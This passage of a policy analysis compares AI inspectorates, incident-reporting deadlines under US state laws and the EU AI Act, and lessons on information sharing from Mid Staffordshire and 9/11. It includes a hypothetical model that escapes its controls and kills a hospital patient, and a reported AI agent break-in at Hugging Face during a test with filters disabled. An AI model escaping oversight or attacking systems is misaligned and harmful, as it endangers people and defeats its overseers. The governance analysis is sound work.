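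A backup inspectorate also needs practice. Downer describes a rudder control on the Boeing 737 that had one working part and one in reserve. In 1995 the American aviation regulator criticised the design because the reserve part could fail without anyone noticing, leaving the aircraft one fault away from disaster. Weaknesses in the EU's national authorities could also go unnoticed while they wait for the postponed high-risk duties to begin. Until an authority has used its powers on real cases, it is a doubtful backup for the AI Office.

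Finally, the company must not be able to choose its inspectors. A developer that declines a test, as Anthropic reportedly did in Britain with Claude Mythos 5.1, may not be trying to avoid criticism. But if developers regularly admitted only inspectors whose methods they liked, those inspectors would increasingly look in the same places, and their findings would become more correlated as their number grew.

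## What does duplicated inspection cost, and how can it be cut?

Duplicated inspection takes up the time of the developer and of the inspectorates' few technical staff, and it can give the developer conflicting instructions that nobody reconciles. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, a single online form saves a developer some paperwork but doesn't free a government scientist to test another model.

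### Where the costs fall

After an incident, a developer spends most of its time finding out what happened, which it would have to do even if it reported to only one authority. As an invented example, suppose the investigation takes 400 hours, one detailed report takes 60 and three short reports take 10 each. Merging the short reports into a single 10-hour report would save 20 of the 490 hours, or about 4%. When the reports have to be written may matter more than the total hours, because the engineers who can explain the incident are often the ones trying to contain it.

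Repeated testing is more wasteful, because skilled testers' time is hard to replace. Suppose developers release six models a month and each of two inspectorates can test three. As in the earlier examples, each inspectorate misses 30% of the dangerous models it tests. If both test the same three, they miss at least 9% of the dangerous models among those three and all of those among the other three. That is at least about 55% overall if dangerous models are spread evenly. If they divide the six between them, they miss 30%.

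A second test can still be the better choice when one model is much more worrying than another. Let D be a model's expected harm, meaning the chance that it is dangerous multiplied by the damage it would then do. Testing model A a second time prevents more harm than testing model B for the first time only if

D(A)/D(B) > 1/(q(1−r)),

where q is again an inspector's miss rate and r the correlation between the two inspectors' misses. With q = 0.3, model A must be more than 3.3 times as worrying as model B if the inspectors are independent, and 6.7 times if the correlation is 0.5. An inspectorate that repeats a colleague's test while other models wait therefore needs a strong reason.

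The cost of conflicting instructions is harder to estimate. After a cyberattack by an AI agent, the police might want the developer to leave its systems untouched as evidence, while an AI regulator wants the fault corrected at once. The laws don't settle such conflicts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for instance, adds to a developer's duties under any other law. One government's wishes can also conflict with another's, as when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to hold back new models from the British institute.

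### One incident and its reports

Imagine that a frontier developer uses one of its released models for its own engineering work. The model escapes its controls, breaks into a Belgian hospital's network and shuts down a system that dispenses drugs. A patient dies. The developer's engineers learn all this at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, while the model still has access to the network. The hospital later restores the system from backups.

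Loss of control that causes a death is a critical safety incident in California and Illinois, and is assumed to be one in New York for this example. None of the three states' reporting provisions is limited to incidents inside the state. In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The fixed deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that the developer in this example has signed (reproduced in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*).

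The state deadlines below come from the Illinois act, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and Counsel Stack's copy of California's provision.

| Report | Recipient | Deadline in this case | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency notice under all three state laws | A suitable authority, such as the police | Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. (24 hours) | None specified |
| New York | The AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. (72 hours) | Optional amendment |
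| Illinois | The Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. (72 hours) | Optional amendment |
| EU | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Saturday 6 March (5 days, for a cyberattack) | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| California | The Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 16 March (15 days) | Optional amendment |

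At least five offices receive a report, not counting the police. One emergency notice might satisfy all three states, since each asks the developer to tell "an authority" suited to the incident. The other reports contain much of the same information.

| Content | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, start and end |
| Why the incident meets the legal definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate item |
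| What happened | Short statement | Short statement | Short statement | Chain of events |
| Whether the incident involved internal use of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the state's form | No separate item |
| Harm and victims, model involved, evidence of its role | No separate items | No separate items | No separate items | Yes |
| Developer's response and advice to authorities | No | No | No | Yes |
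| Root cause and related patterns, including near misses | No | No | No | Yes, by the final report |

The developer could send nearly the same page to all three states. The European report repeats the date and the basic account but requires much more information, and an inspectorate could learn something from its later stages that it would not learn from the state reports.

The deadlines run from different moments. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, and Illinois's when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. New York's can start at that point or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The EU's starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and its length depends on the harm. The developer would have had two days if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure,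 ten days for a death with no cyberattack, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The company therefore has to classify the harm before it knows when the EU report is due.

Law firms' summaries of the Illinois act left unclear when incident reporting begins. The act's requirements for risk plans and audits start in 2028, but its section on incident reports gives no later start date. That suggests incident reporting begins when the act takes effect, on 1 January 2027.

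Duplicated reports can also distort the public record. From 2027, California will publish yearly figures on the incidents it has reviewed. New York will do the same from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. All three will anonymise and aggregate the information, so a reader who added up the totals could unknowingly count the hospital attack three times. The states could avoid this by giving each incident a shared reference number and publishing a joint total.

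From December 2027, providers of high-risk AI systems will also have to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that this duty falls under Article 73 of the AI Act. The hospital may have its own duties under cybersecurity and data protection law. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which reviews nine safety-critical industries, excludes security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, but acknowledges that these can be related to safety incidents. In the hospital case, a single event would be both an AI safety failure and a cyberattack.

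### What other fields have found

Reporting duties can multiply, as they have in American cybersecurity. In a 2023 report to Congress, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. It recommended a common definition of a reportable incident, common deadlines and a model form.

Progress since then has been slow. A law of March 2022 had already required the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to write a general reporting rule for critical infrastructure. The final version was due in autumn 2025, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). The government then postponed it to May 2026, and a CISA official told CyberScoop that the extra time would help lighten the burden and harmonise the rule with other agencies' rules. A lapse in the department's funding in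 spring 2026 delayed meetings with industry, and by July CISA expected to finish in September, about a year late, as Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported. Agencies that start with separate rules can evidently spend years bringing them together, which is a reason for AI inspectorates to agree on definitions and forms early.

In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied public-private partnerships in Chinese infrastructure, in which private contractors build or run public facilities. Contractors faced higher compliance costs where government bodies overlapped more, though equal increases in overlap didn't add equal costs. Contracts were also more likely to end early where compliance costs were higher. Both results held after controlling for political and economic factors, but a study of this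 kind can't rule out every other explanation. Reforms that reduced the number of jurisdictions or centralised legislation weakened the effects. Something similar to early termination could plausibly happen in AI, since a developer that finds voluntary testing too burdensome can stop taking part.

In England, Penny Dash reviewed six bodies concerned with patient safety for the government in 2025, including the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates failures without assigning blame. Dash's main complaint, ahead of paperwork, was that many organisations were making recommendations to the health service, often with little attention to their cost or to which mattered most. Hospitals had to work out the priorities themselves. The review proposed moving the investigations body into the commission as a separate branch.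 That could bring the advice together, but hospital staff may speak less freely to an investigator whose parent organisation can penalise their employer. An AI incident investigator placed inside an enforcement office would have the same problem.

### Accepting another regime's compliance

A government can remove a duplicate duty by accepting compliance with someone else's rule. California, New York and Illinois do this for federal rules through equivalence clauses. State officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to their own. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, the state treats it as compliant for as long as it follows that standard. Breaking the federal standard also violates state law, so the state can still punish the developer.

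California's and New York's clauses cover incident reporting. Illinois's can cover the whole act, but only if the federal regime also requires independent audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the other two clauses lack this condition. New York requires a developer that uses the federal route to send the state a copy of each federal incident report at the same time. California's and Illinois's clauses don't require this, so officials in those states might have to rely on a federal agency to tell them about incidents.

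For now the clauses save developers little, and they would eliminate none of the reports in the hospital example. Neither the June 2026 executive order nor the White House accord creates an incident-reporting duty that a state could accept in place of its own. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a future federal framework could qualify if it covered audits, incident reports and risk assessments. The clauses also don't let a developer meet New York's requirements by reporting to California, or either state's requirements by reporting to the EU.

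Lawmakers have considered a wider version in a separate Illinois General Assembly bill. As introduced, it would have accepted a developer's safety protocol if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety requirements in the EU's code or entered into a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The risk is that two regimes can have similar written rules while one is weakly enforced. If a state relies on a federal office that has no staff to read the reports, it removes the only working check along with the duplicate form.

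Equivalence rules can also send information to the wrong specialists. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems proposed that companies in sectors with equivalent reporting duties, such as critical infrastructure, use the AI Act's procedure only for violations of fundamental rights. They would report other incidents under their sector's rules. An energy regulator might then learn of a faulty AI system that hospitals and banks also use, but the AI authority might not.

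Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) notes that the 2022 US cyber law also exempts firms from reporting if they already give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time. The exception applies only where that agency and CISA have an agreement and a means of sharing the reports. This second condition makes the exception safer, but firms get no relief until the agencies have negotiated.

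### One form and one portal

Governments can adopt a common form so that several authorities ask the same questions. They can do this without building a common portal, which would send one submission to all of those authorities.

The EU's reporting template for advanced models is a good starting point for a shared form. The Commission published it on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The template follows the nine items in the code of practice. With two more fields, one for why the incident meets a state's definition and one for whether it involved internal use, a single form could serve California, New York, Illinois and the EU. The developer could complete the basic fields within 72 hours and add the rest as its investigation continued. The form would also need a field for the stage a report had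 reached, and act legal remarked that one would expect such a field in the Commission's template.

Shared forms tend to grow, however, because every authority can add questions without bearing the full burden of answering them. A badly worded question would also mislead every recipient in the same way.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single portal for reporting cyber and data incidents, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run it. According to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*, the portal would cover reports under five laws, including those on data protection, network security and the digital resilience of banks. The AI Act is not one of them. In the hospital example, the hospital could use the portal for its cyber and data reports, but the developer would still have to report separately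 to the AI Office.

The governments of Italy, France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Sweden supported simpler rules but objected to an EU portal, according to Agenda Digitale's *Cyber, Europa divisa*. They feared that it would be added to working national systems and give companies one more interface to manage. They argued that most of the companies concerned operate mainly within one country and would gain nothing from it. They also warned that a central store of Europe's cyber weaknesses would be an extremely attractive target for hostile states.

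Their first two objections apply less to frontier AI, where a few companies operate across many countries and most of the reporting systems are new. The security objection applies at least as strongly, since an incident report might describe how a model escaped its controls. Sending copies to five offices also creates five targets, but a thief who broke into one might not find every company's reports. A portal could reduce the danger by forwarding reports without keeping them.

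On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed a joint position on simpler data, privacy and cyber reporting rules (Council of the EU, *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules*, 2026). The Council and the European Parliament must still agree on a common text before the changes become law.

### Joint inspections and a lead inspectorate

Inspectorates can save time by visiting a company or interviewing its staff together. Two inspectorates would send one request for documents and attend the same interviews, but write separate conclusions. Under the AI Act, national authorities and the Commission can propose joint investigations of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more member states.

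A joint visit saves the developer more time than it saves the inspectorates, which must still send their own people. It can also lead the inspectorates to make similar mistakes, since they all hear the same explanations. They can limit this by sharing the factual interviews but each choosing their own technical tests. They also have to agree on dates, and an urgent inspection shouldn't wait for the slowest participant.

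A lead inspectorate goes further by handling the case on behalf of the others. It is the best remedy for conflicting demands, because the company gets one set of instructions. Under EU data protection law, for example, the authority in the country where a company has its main establishment leads on cross-border cases, and the other authorities concerned can object to its draft decision.

The WhatsApp case shows why the right to object matters. Ireland's data protection authority proposed fining the messaging service €30 million to €50 million. Other national authorities objected, the European Data Protection Board told Ireland to reconsider, and in 2021 the final fine was €225 million. Without that challenge, companies would have had more reason to base themselves wherever the lead authority was mildest. But the objections also took time, and a lead inspectorate with too many large companies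 to supervise can delay everyone else.

A lead agency for AI incidents would need authority to settle urgent disputes, such as whether a developer should shut a model down or preserve it as evidence. Other agencies could keep the right to inspect if the lead agency failed to act by a set date. No American state can make itself the lead over the others, so the states would need an agreement among themselves or a federal law.

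### Reusing test results

Of these remedies, reusing test results saves technical staff the most work. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have done this for chemicals since 1981. Each member accepts safety data from another's laboratories if the tests followed agreed methods and laboratory standards, then makes its own decision about the chemical. AI inspectorates could likewise share the evidence from a test and still disagree about whether a model was safe enough to release.

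Models are harder to compare than chemicals. The EU's code recognises that one model can exist in many versions, with different training, tools or safeguards. A cyberattack test on a model without internet access may reveal little about an agent that can browse and run code. To reuse a result safely, an inspectorate needs to know which version the testers used, what tools it had, how they prompted it and how they scored the answers. The code suggests that a developer can show its tests are reproducible by giving the AI Office enough of the data, code and documentation. The office could then rerun a test or change one condition.

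American law makes some of this exchange difficult. Illinois gives its auditors access to unredacted material, but lets developers forbid them to copy or remove it. The developer sends the state only a redacted report. An inspectorate elsewhere could read the auditor's conclusions but might not be able to check them against the evidence.

Reusing another inspectorate's results also passes on its mistakes, so an inspectorate should rerun a random sample before relying on the rest. If 10% of the results are wrong in a way that a rerun would reveal, rerunning 10 of them gives a 65% chance of finding at least one error, and rerunning 20 gives an 88% chance. The inspectorate could then use the staff time it saves to test for dangers that the original inspectorate ignored.

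### Are three similar state laws wasteful?

Supporters of the state laws see their similarity as a strength. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes their definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared model as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said her state's law and California's created a "unified benchmark", according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. Latham & Watkins advised developers that programmes built for California and New York should need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit requirement.

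Critics say the differences between state laws are adding up. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points to New York's 72-hour deadline and calls the law "another unique state standard". Registration rules also differ. California doesn't require registration, New York requires renewal every two years, and Illinois requires it every year and charges large developers for the cost of running the scheme. Even where laws use similar wording, officials in different states could disagree about whether the same event was a critical safety incident.

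For incident reports, the supporters have the better case so far. A developer can follow the 72-hour deadline in every state and send each one almost the same short statement. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the extra cost is trivial compared with the harm these laws address. The duty may be a greater burden for smaller frontier developers, but they would also fill in the same few fields. The public gains little from the repeated reports, though, unless officials in different states ask different questions about them.

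Audits could change the balance, because they take far more work than a one-page report. In May 2026 a New York State Senate bill proposed a separate system of third-party verification for the state. Another bill, introduced on 15 May (New York State Senate, 2026), would have the state's AI office set minimum standards for developers' safety plans by July 2028. If New York accepted an Illinois audit and asked only for what it left out, one examination could serve both states. If each state insisted on its own auditor, method and timetable, developers would pay twice and the states would compete for the same few qualified people. Federal pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state law, would end that competition but also remove the audit unless Congress replaced it with an equivalent.

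## Why do inspectorates fail to share information, and what makes sharing work?

Inspectorates can divide their work sensibly and still miss a danger because each keeps its findings to itself. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a developer's safeguards are failing. One inspectorate has received evasive answers from the developer, another has a poor test result, and a worried engineer has spoken to a third. Each piece of evidence is four times as likely to turn up if the safeguards are failing as if they are sound. The pieces are also independent of one another.

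Such evidence is easiest to combine as odds. A 2% chance means odds of 1 to 49, and each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by four.

| Pieces of evidence | Odds that the safeguards are failing | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| One | 4 to 49 | 7.5% |
| Two | 16 to 49 | 25% |
| Three | 64 to 49 | 57% |

Each of the three inspectorates alone would put the chance of failure at about 7.5%, but if all three shared their information, they would put it at about 57%. If an inspectorate opens a full investigation only when the chance reaches 20%, none would open one alone, but any two would if they shared information.

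The three inspectorates have to share their evidence, along with their judgement of how strongly it points to failure. A rule that they share only confirmed concerns would fail here because none of them has a confirmed concern to share. Averaging their conclusions would also fail, because the average of three estimates of 7.5% is still 7.5%.

Pooling can also lead officials to overestimate the risk. If all three inspectorates hold copies of one report, they have only one piece of evidence, and the right estimate is still 7.5%. An official who counted it three times would get 57% and might halt a safe model. This could easily happen with incident reports, since a developer can send almost the same page to California, New York and Illinois. Anyone who pools evidence therefore needs to know where each piece came from.

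### What keeps information apart

Companies hand over source code and security plans partly because the law protects this information from disclosure. Officials who disclose it unlawfully can lose their jobs or face prosecution, but they are seldom punished for withholding a warning, because nobody can show what would have happened if they had shared it. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise against sharing wherever the rules are unclear, especially when trade secrets are involved, since a rival could profit from knowing how a developer trains its models.

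Classification limits information to people with security clearance, even when others might need it. A state official or a European authority without clearance could spend weeks looking for a weakness that the US National Security Agency had already found in its classified tests.

Private evaluators work under contracts, and a non-disclosure agreement can stop them from warning a government about a flaw or telling one developer what they saw at another. The Illinois General Assembly's act allows similar terms in compulsory audits. A developer can forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises, so the auditor may have little record of the evidence beyond memory.

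Incompatible records can keep inspectorates from connecting related facts as effectively as a legal ban on sharing them. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026 and attributed it to an autonomous agent. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). One of those models was unreleased. If one inspectorate had filed Hugging Face's account under "cyberattack, culprit unknown" and another had filed a test report on the unreleased model under a code name, a search for either file would not have found the other.

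The American states have avoided part of this problem by defining a critical safety incident in the same words. California, Illinois and New York also set the same threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. One law firm's summary put New York's threshold at 100, which does not match the final text.

Inspectorates also compete for budgets and credit. A team that finds a dangerous flaw would like to announce it, and another inspectorate that hears of it early might do so first. Fear of blame can be harder to overcome than rivalry. Passing on a warning leaves a record that both the sender and the recipient had it. If a disaster follows, investigators will ask both why they didn't act. Both may therefore prefer a vague conversation to a clear letter, and changing confidentiality law won't remove that fear.

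### What AI laws allow

Large frontier developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. New York's and Illinois's acts impose the same duty. These summaries could be the earliest warning a state receives, because a developer's staff often use a model before anyone else. Staff also sometimes use models with fewer safeguards. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began during an internal test in which OpenAI's researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

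The three states differ in what officials may do with the summaries. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois act.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| May officials pass on incident reports? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May they pass on internal-use summaries? | Not on the list of what they may send | Yes | Not on the list of what they may send |
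| To whom? | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
| Must they weigh secrecy and security first? | Yes, "strongly" | They may | Yes, "strongly" |

California and Illinois also tell officials to limit access to the summaries to staff with a "specific need to know". Neither state expressly bans passing them on, even to warn a federal agency. But when a legislature lists what an office may send and leaves one item out, courts often infer that the omission was deliberate, so most officials would probably not risk sharing the summaries.

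Arnold and Llerena find the restriction confusing because internal-use assessments may be the most likely source of information about national security threats, which states often lack the expertise to handle. An earlier version of California's bill would have required developers to publish these assessments, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Lawmakers instead made them confidential, saying that publication could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That reason justifies keeping the summaries from the public, but it only weakly supports withholding them from a federal agency that can keep them confidential.

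New York's law may provide a way round the gap. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Once it takes effect in January, the largest developers will have to send New York summaries of much the same assessments that they send to California. The New York office can forward its copies to Washington but does not have to, and the copies stay exempt from the state's public-records law. The act's phrase "other governmental entities" is broad enough to cover California's office and perhaps a foreign regulator, while the lists in California and Illinois mention neither other states nor foreign governments.

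Article 78 of the EU AI Act, *Confidentiality*, binds the Commission, national authorities, the bodies that certify AI systems and anyone else involved in applying the act. They must protect trade secrets, source code, inspections, legal proceedings, security interests and classified information. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. Deletion protects companies, but it can also prevent authorities from noticing patterns. If one authority deletes an unexplained test result in 2028 and another finds a similar result in 2029, nobody can compare them.

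Article 78 expressly preserves the rights and duties of authorities inside the EU to exchange information across borders, so they can still warn one another. It is stricter about certain high-risk systems that police, border and asylum authorities use. If disclosing confidential information that authorities have exchanged about such a system would endanger security, anyone who wants to disclose it must first consult the authority that supplied it and the deployer. Authorities may not include sensitive operational data in these exchanges.

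The article also allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators of countries outside the EU where necessary, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena recommend using this provision because the AI Office will receive information that bears on American security. However, the article refers to "regulatory authorities", and the American and British testing institutes can't regulate anyone. On a narrow reading they might not qualify, even though they have the staff best able to understand the evidence.

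Confidentiality can limit what even two teams in one organisation share. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces data protection law in the EU's institutions and now supervises their AI as well. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, its head, Wiewiórowski (2026), told members of the European Parliament that the office had set up a separate AI unit and was considering new rules of procedure. The rules would be meant to let the AI and data protection teams cooperate while protecting confidentiality, sharing only strictly necessary information and respecting each other's independence.

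### The Mid Staffordshire inquiry

Between about 2005 and 2009, many patients at Stafford Hospital in England received appalling care. Some went without food, water or pain relief, and relatives found others lying in soiled sheets. Several public bodies were supposed to notice but did not. A public inquiry led by the barrister Robert Francis examined why, and reported in February 2013.

In February 2008, while the poor care continued, the trust that ran the hospital gained foundation status, a mark of good management that brought more freedom from government control. The table lists the inquiry's findings about the bodies around the trust. Its sources are Prime Minister David Cameron's statement in Parallel Parliament's *Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust (Inquiry)* (2013) and a summary by HFMA, the association of health service finance staff.

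| Body | Its job | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care trust | Buy hospital care for local people | Assumed that others were checking quality, so collected little information about it |
| Strategic health authority | Oversee health services in the region | Was too remote from patients to notice signs of danger |
| Healthcare Commission | Inspect the quality of care | Had concerns about the trust, but failed to protect patients |
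| Monitor | Approve and regulate foundation trusts | Looked mainly at finance and governance, and learned of the commission's concerns only after approving the trust |
| Health secretary | Support or reject the application for foundation status | Backed it without adequate information |

In the clearest example of a silo, Monitor had to decide whether the trust was well run, while the Healthcare Commission had evidence that it might not be. Monitor's approval may also have done harm, because other overseers could take it as a sign that the trust was sound.

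The primary care trust failed in a different way. It had collected so little information that a shared database would have done little good. It assumed that someone else was watching, which resembles the shirking that Sagan feared among guards at nuclear sites, except that the trust may never have known what the others were doing. Many doctors also kept quiet, so some of the most useful evidence never reached any regulator.

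According to HFMA, the inquiry also found that officials gave more weight to good news about the health service than to information that might cause concern. Sharing information doesn't correct this bias. In the opening example, an official who treated each piece of evidence as half as strong as it was would reach a probability of 14% instead of 57% after hearing all three, and would still not open an investigation.

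The Health Foundation, a British health charity, noted that constant reorganisation made these problems worse by causing a loss of corporate memory. The Healthcare Commission closed in 2009, and the Care Quality Commission took over its work. Francis found evidence in the new body of a "defensive, institutional instinct to attack those who criticise it". AI inspectorates are also prone to reorganisation. The American testing unit has had three names since 2023. When experienced staff leave, an inspectorate loses any suspicions they never wrote down.

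Monitor's *Mid Staffs*, its response to the inquiry, describes working much more closely with the Care Quality Commission. The two told each other about concerns and jointly commissioned investigations. They discussed applicants for foundation trust status as well as existing trusts, which mattered because the problems at Stafford were missed when it was an applicant. From 2013 the health service also ran quality surveillance groups, in which regulators and buyers of care compared what they knew about each provider in their area. Monitor's response describes procedures but gives no evidence of their results. In 2016 Monitor became part of a new body, which created another risk that its knowledge would be lost.

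### The 9/11 Commission and hindsight

The 9/11 Commission found a similar pattern among American intelligence agencies. By March 2000 the CIA knew that one future hijacker had an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. It didn't put either man on the government's watchlist until August 2001. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned about suspicious students at flight schools, but his memo did not reach the colleagues in Minneapolis who arrested one such student in August.

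The commission found that officials had often misread the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations as stricter than they were. It also criticised the "need to know" principle, which assumes that someone can tell in advance who will need information. California and Illinois have since adopted that principle for their internal-use summaries.

People who conduct inquiries of this kind already know which warnings turned out to be right. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued in 1962 that the signs of the coming attack on Pearl Harbor had been hard to pick out among many others that led nowhere. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events. Participants who were told how an event ended thought that ending had been more likely than participants who were not told. Stafford's warnings were ambiguous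 too. The hospital attributed its high death rate to errors in recording patients' illnesses, and academics disputed how to interpret the figures.

The opening example shows how far this objection goes. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 reviews involve failing safeguards, and each kind of evidence turns up in 40% of those reviews and 10% of the rest. A single inspectorate would see its warning sign in 8 of the 20 failing cases, but also in 98 of the 980 sound ones. After a disaster, an inquiry would pick out one of the 8 and ask why nobody had acted, without seeing the 98 sound cases that had the same warning sign.

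So it is often unfair to blame one inspectorate for ignoring one sign, but this is also a reason to share information. If three inspectorates act whenever at least two of them see a warning sign, they catch about 7 of the 20 failures and raise about 27 false alarms instead of 98. They still miss most of the failures, and most of their alarms are still false, but each alarm is much more likely to be right. An inquiry can reduce hindsight bias by also looking for cases where the same signs were not followed by a failure.

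### Which remedies help

A legal gateway permits officials to disclose something they would otherwise have to keep secret. Examples are New York's clause on internal-use summaries and the exception for other countries in Article 78. Gateways are easy to create, and they help cautious officials who would share if they were sure they could. California and Illinois could close their gap by adding a few words to the lists of what officials may send. But gateways don't overcome rivalry or fear of blame, because officials can decline to use them.

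American cybersecurity policy suggests what a gateway should cover. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a statement on companies sharing information about cyber threats. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, the statement treated sharing technical details, such as the signature of an attack, as unlikely to breach competition law, and distinguished them from prices, customers and business plans. An AI gateway could similarly cover attack methods and failures of safeguards, with stricter rules for release dates and training budgets. The distinction would matter most if developers could also read what inspectorates shared, because knowing each other's launch plans could help them coordinate. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that combining regulation with a competition-law exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

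A duty to share puts more pressure on an agency that would rather keep quiet, and the EU has several such duties. Under the EU AI Act's article *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, national authorities that supervise certain banks should report to the European Central Bank without delay anything that may interest it. Authorities must also tell the Commission and competition authorities each year about findings that may be relevant to competition law. An annual report suits a slow problem such as market power, but it would come too late to help with a failing safeguard.

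Another duty applies when a national authority investigating a high-risk system can't obtain information about the underlying model and asks the AI Office for help. Before the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act, the act's *Article 75* required the office to supply the relevant information within 30 days. The deadline makes delay visible, but the duty depends on a request, and an authority that suspects nothing won't make one.

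A duty to send everything would overcome this weakness, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns that vague mandates can bury recipients in information without context or clear relevance. An agency that fears blame would have good reason to send too much, so that it could later show it had told everyone. The best duties therefore specify what triggers them, who must receive the information and how soon. For example, an inspectorate might have to notify two named colleagues within a week whenever a test shows that a released model's safeguards have failed.

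A shared secure store lets inspectorates search each other's findings without having to know which one to ask. It could have connected the two imaginary files on the Hugging Face break-in if both used the same identifier for the unreleased model. But it would also be an attractive target for spies, as six European governments said of the proposed EU portal for cyber reports.

An index is safer because it would record only that an inspectorate was concerned about a certain developer, model and type of danger. When two entries matched, it would alert both inspectorates, which could then talk directly under whatever legal gateway applied. An index also makes it easier to take part, because officials can log a weak suspicion without setting out the evidence. But even a bare entry can be sensitive, since news that three agencies were worried about one model could move a company's share price.

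Secondment, in which one inspectorate lends staff to another for some months, works where written exchange is difficult. A seconded expert can explain which results the testers themselves distrust, which a report may not mention. An expert with the right clearance can also read a classified file where it is held, so nobody has to send it. However, the expert may learn things that the home inspectorate needs but cannot lawfully receive. Frontier AI inspectorates also have few experts to lend.

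Regular meetings take few resources and build the trust that informal warnings depend on. The EU's national authorities already meet in an Administrative Cooperation Group, according to Wiewiórowski. But general discussion is unlikely to bring out a weak suspicion about one company. It would be better to go through a fixed list of developers and ask every inspectorate the same question about each, as the quality surveillance groups did with hospitals.

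Each inspectorate should then say whether it has found a problem, has looked and found none, or has not looked. In the example with 1,000 reviews, the chance of failure is 25% based on two warnings alone. It falls to 18% if the third inspectorate has looked and found nothing, but stays at 25% if that inspectorate hasn't looked, in which case someone should ask it to. Asking the primary care trust whether it had looked at Stafford might have exposed its assumption that others were checking.

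For frontier AI, the best place to start is with a simple index and meetings about named developers. Inspectorates can set up both without settling every legal question, and the meetings would show which legal barriers hinder sharing. Gateways and duties can then deal with those barriers. A full common store would be harder to justify until the inspectorates had shown they could protect it.

### What sharing costs

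Sharing a secret with more offices makes a leak more likely. If each of five offices has a 2% chance of leaking a document in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one leaks it is nearly 10%. One large leak can undo years of progress on sharing. After 2001 the American government opened many files to more of its own staff. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, passed about 250,000 diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks. In response, the State Department cut its cable database off from the military network she had used. An AI inspectorate can limit the damage from a leak by telling every colleague that a safeguard failed, but giving the attack method only to those who will test it.

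Sharing can also make developers less candid. The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It also warns against letting a voluntary disclosure trigger a formal reporting duty. The forum speaks for companies that would benefit from lighter enforcement, but its prediction is plausible, especially where inspection is voluntary. A developer that lets the British institute test an unreleased model might refuse next time if the institute had sent the results to the AI Office, which can fine developers.

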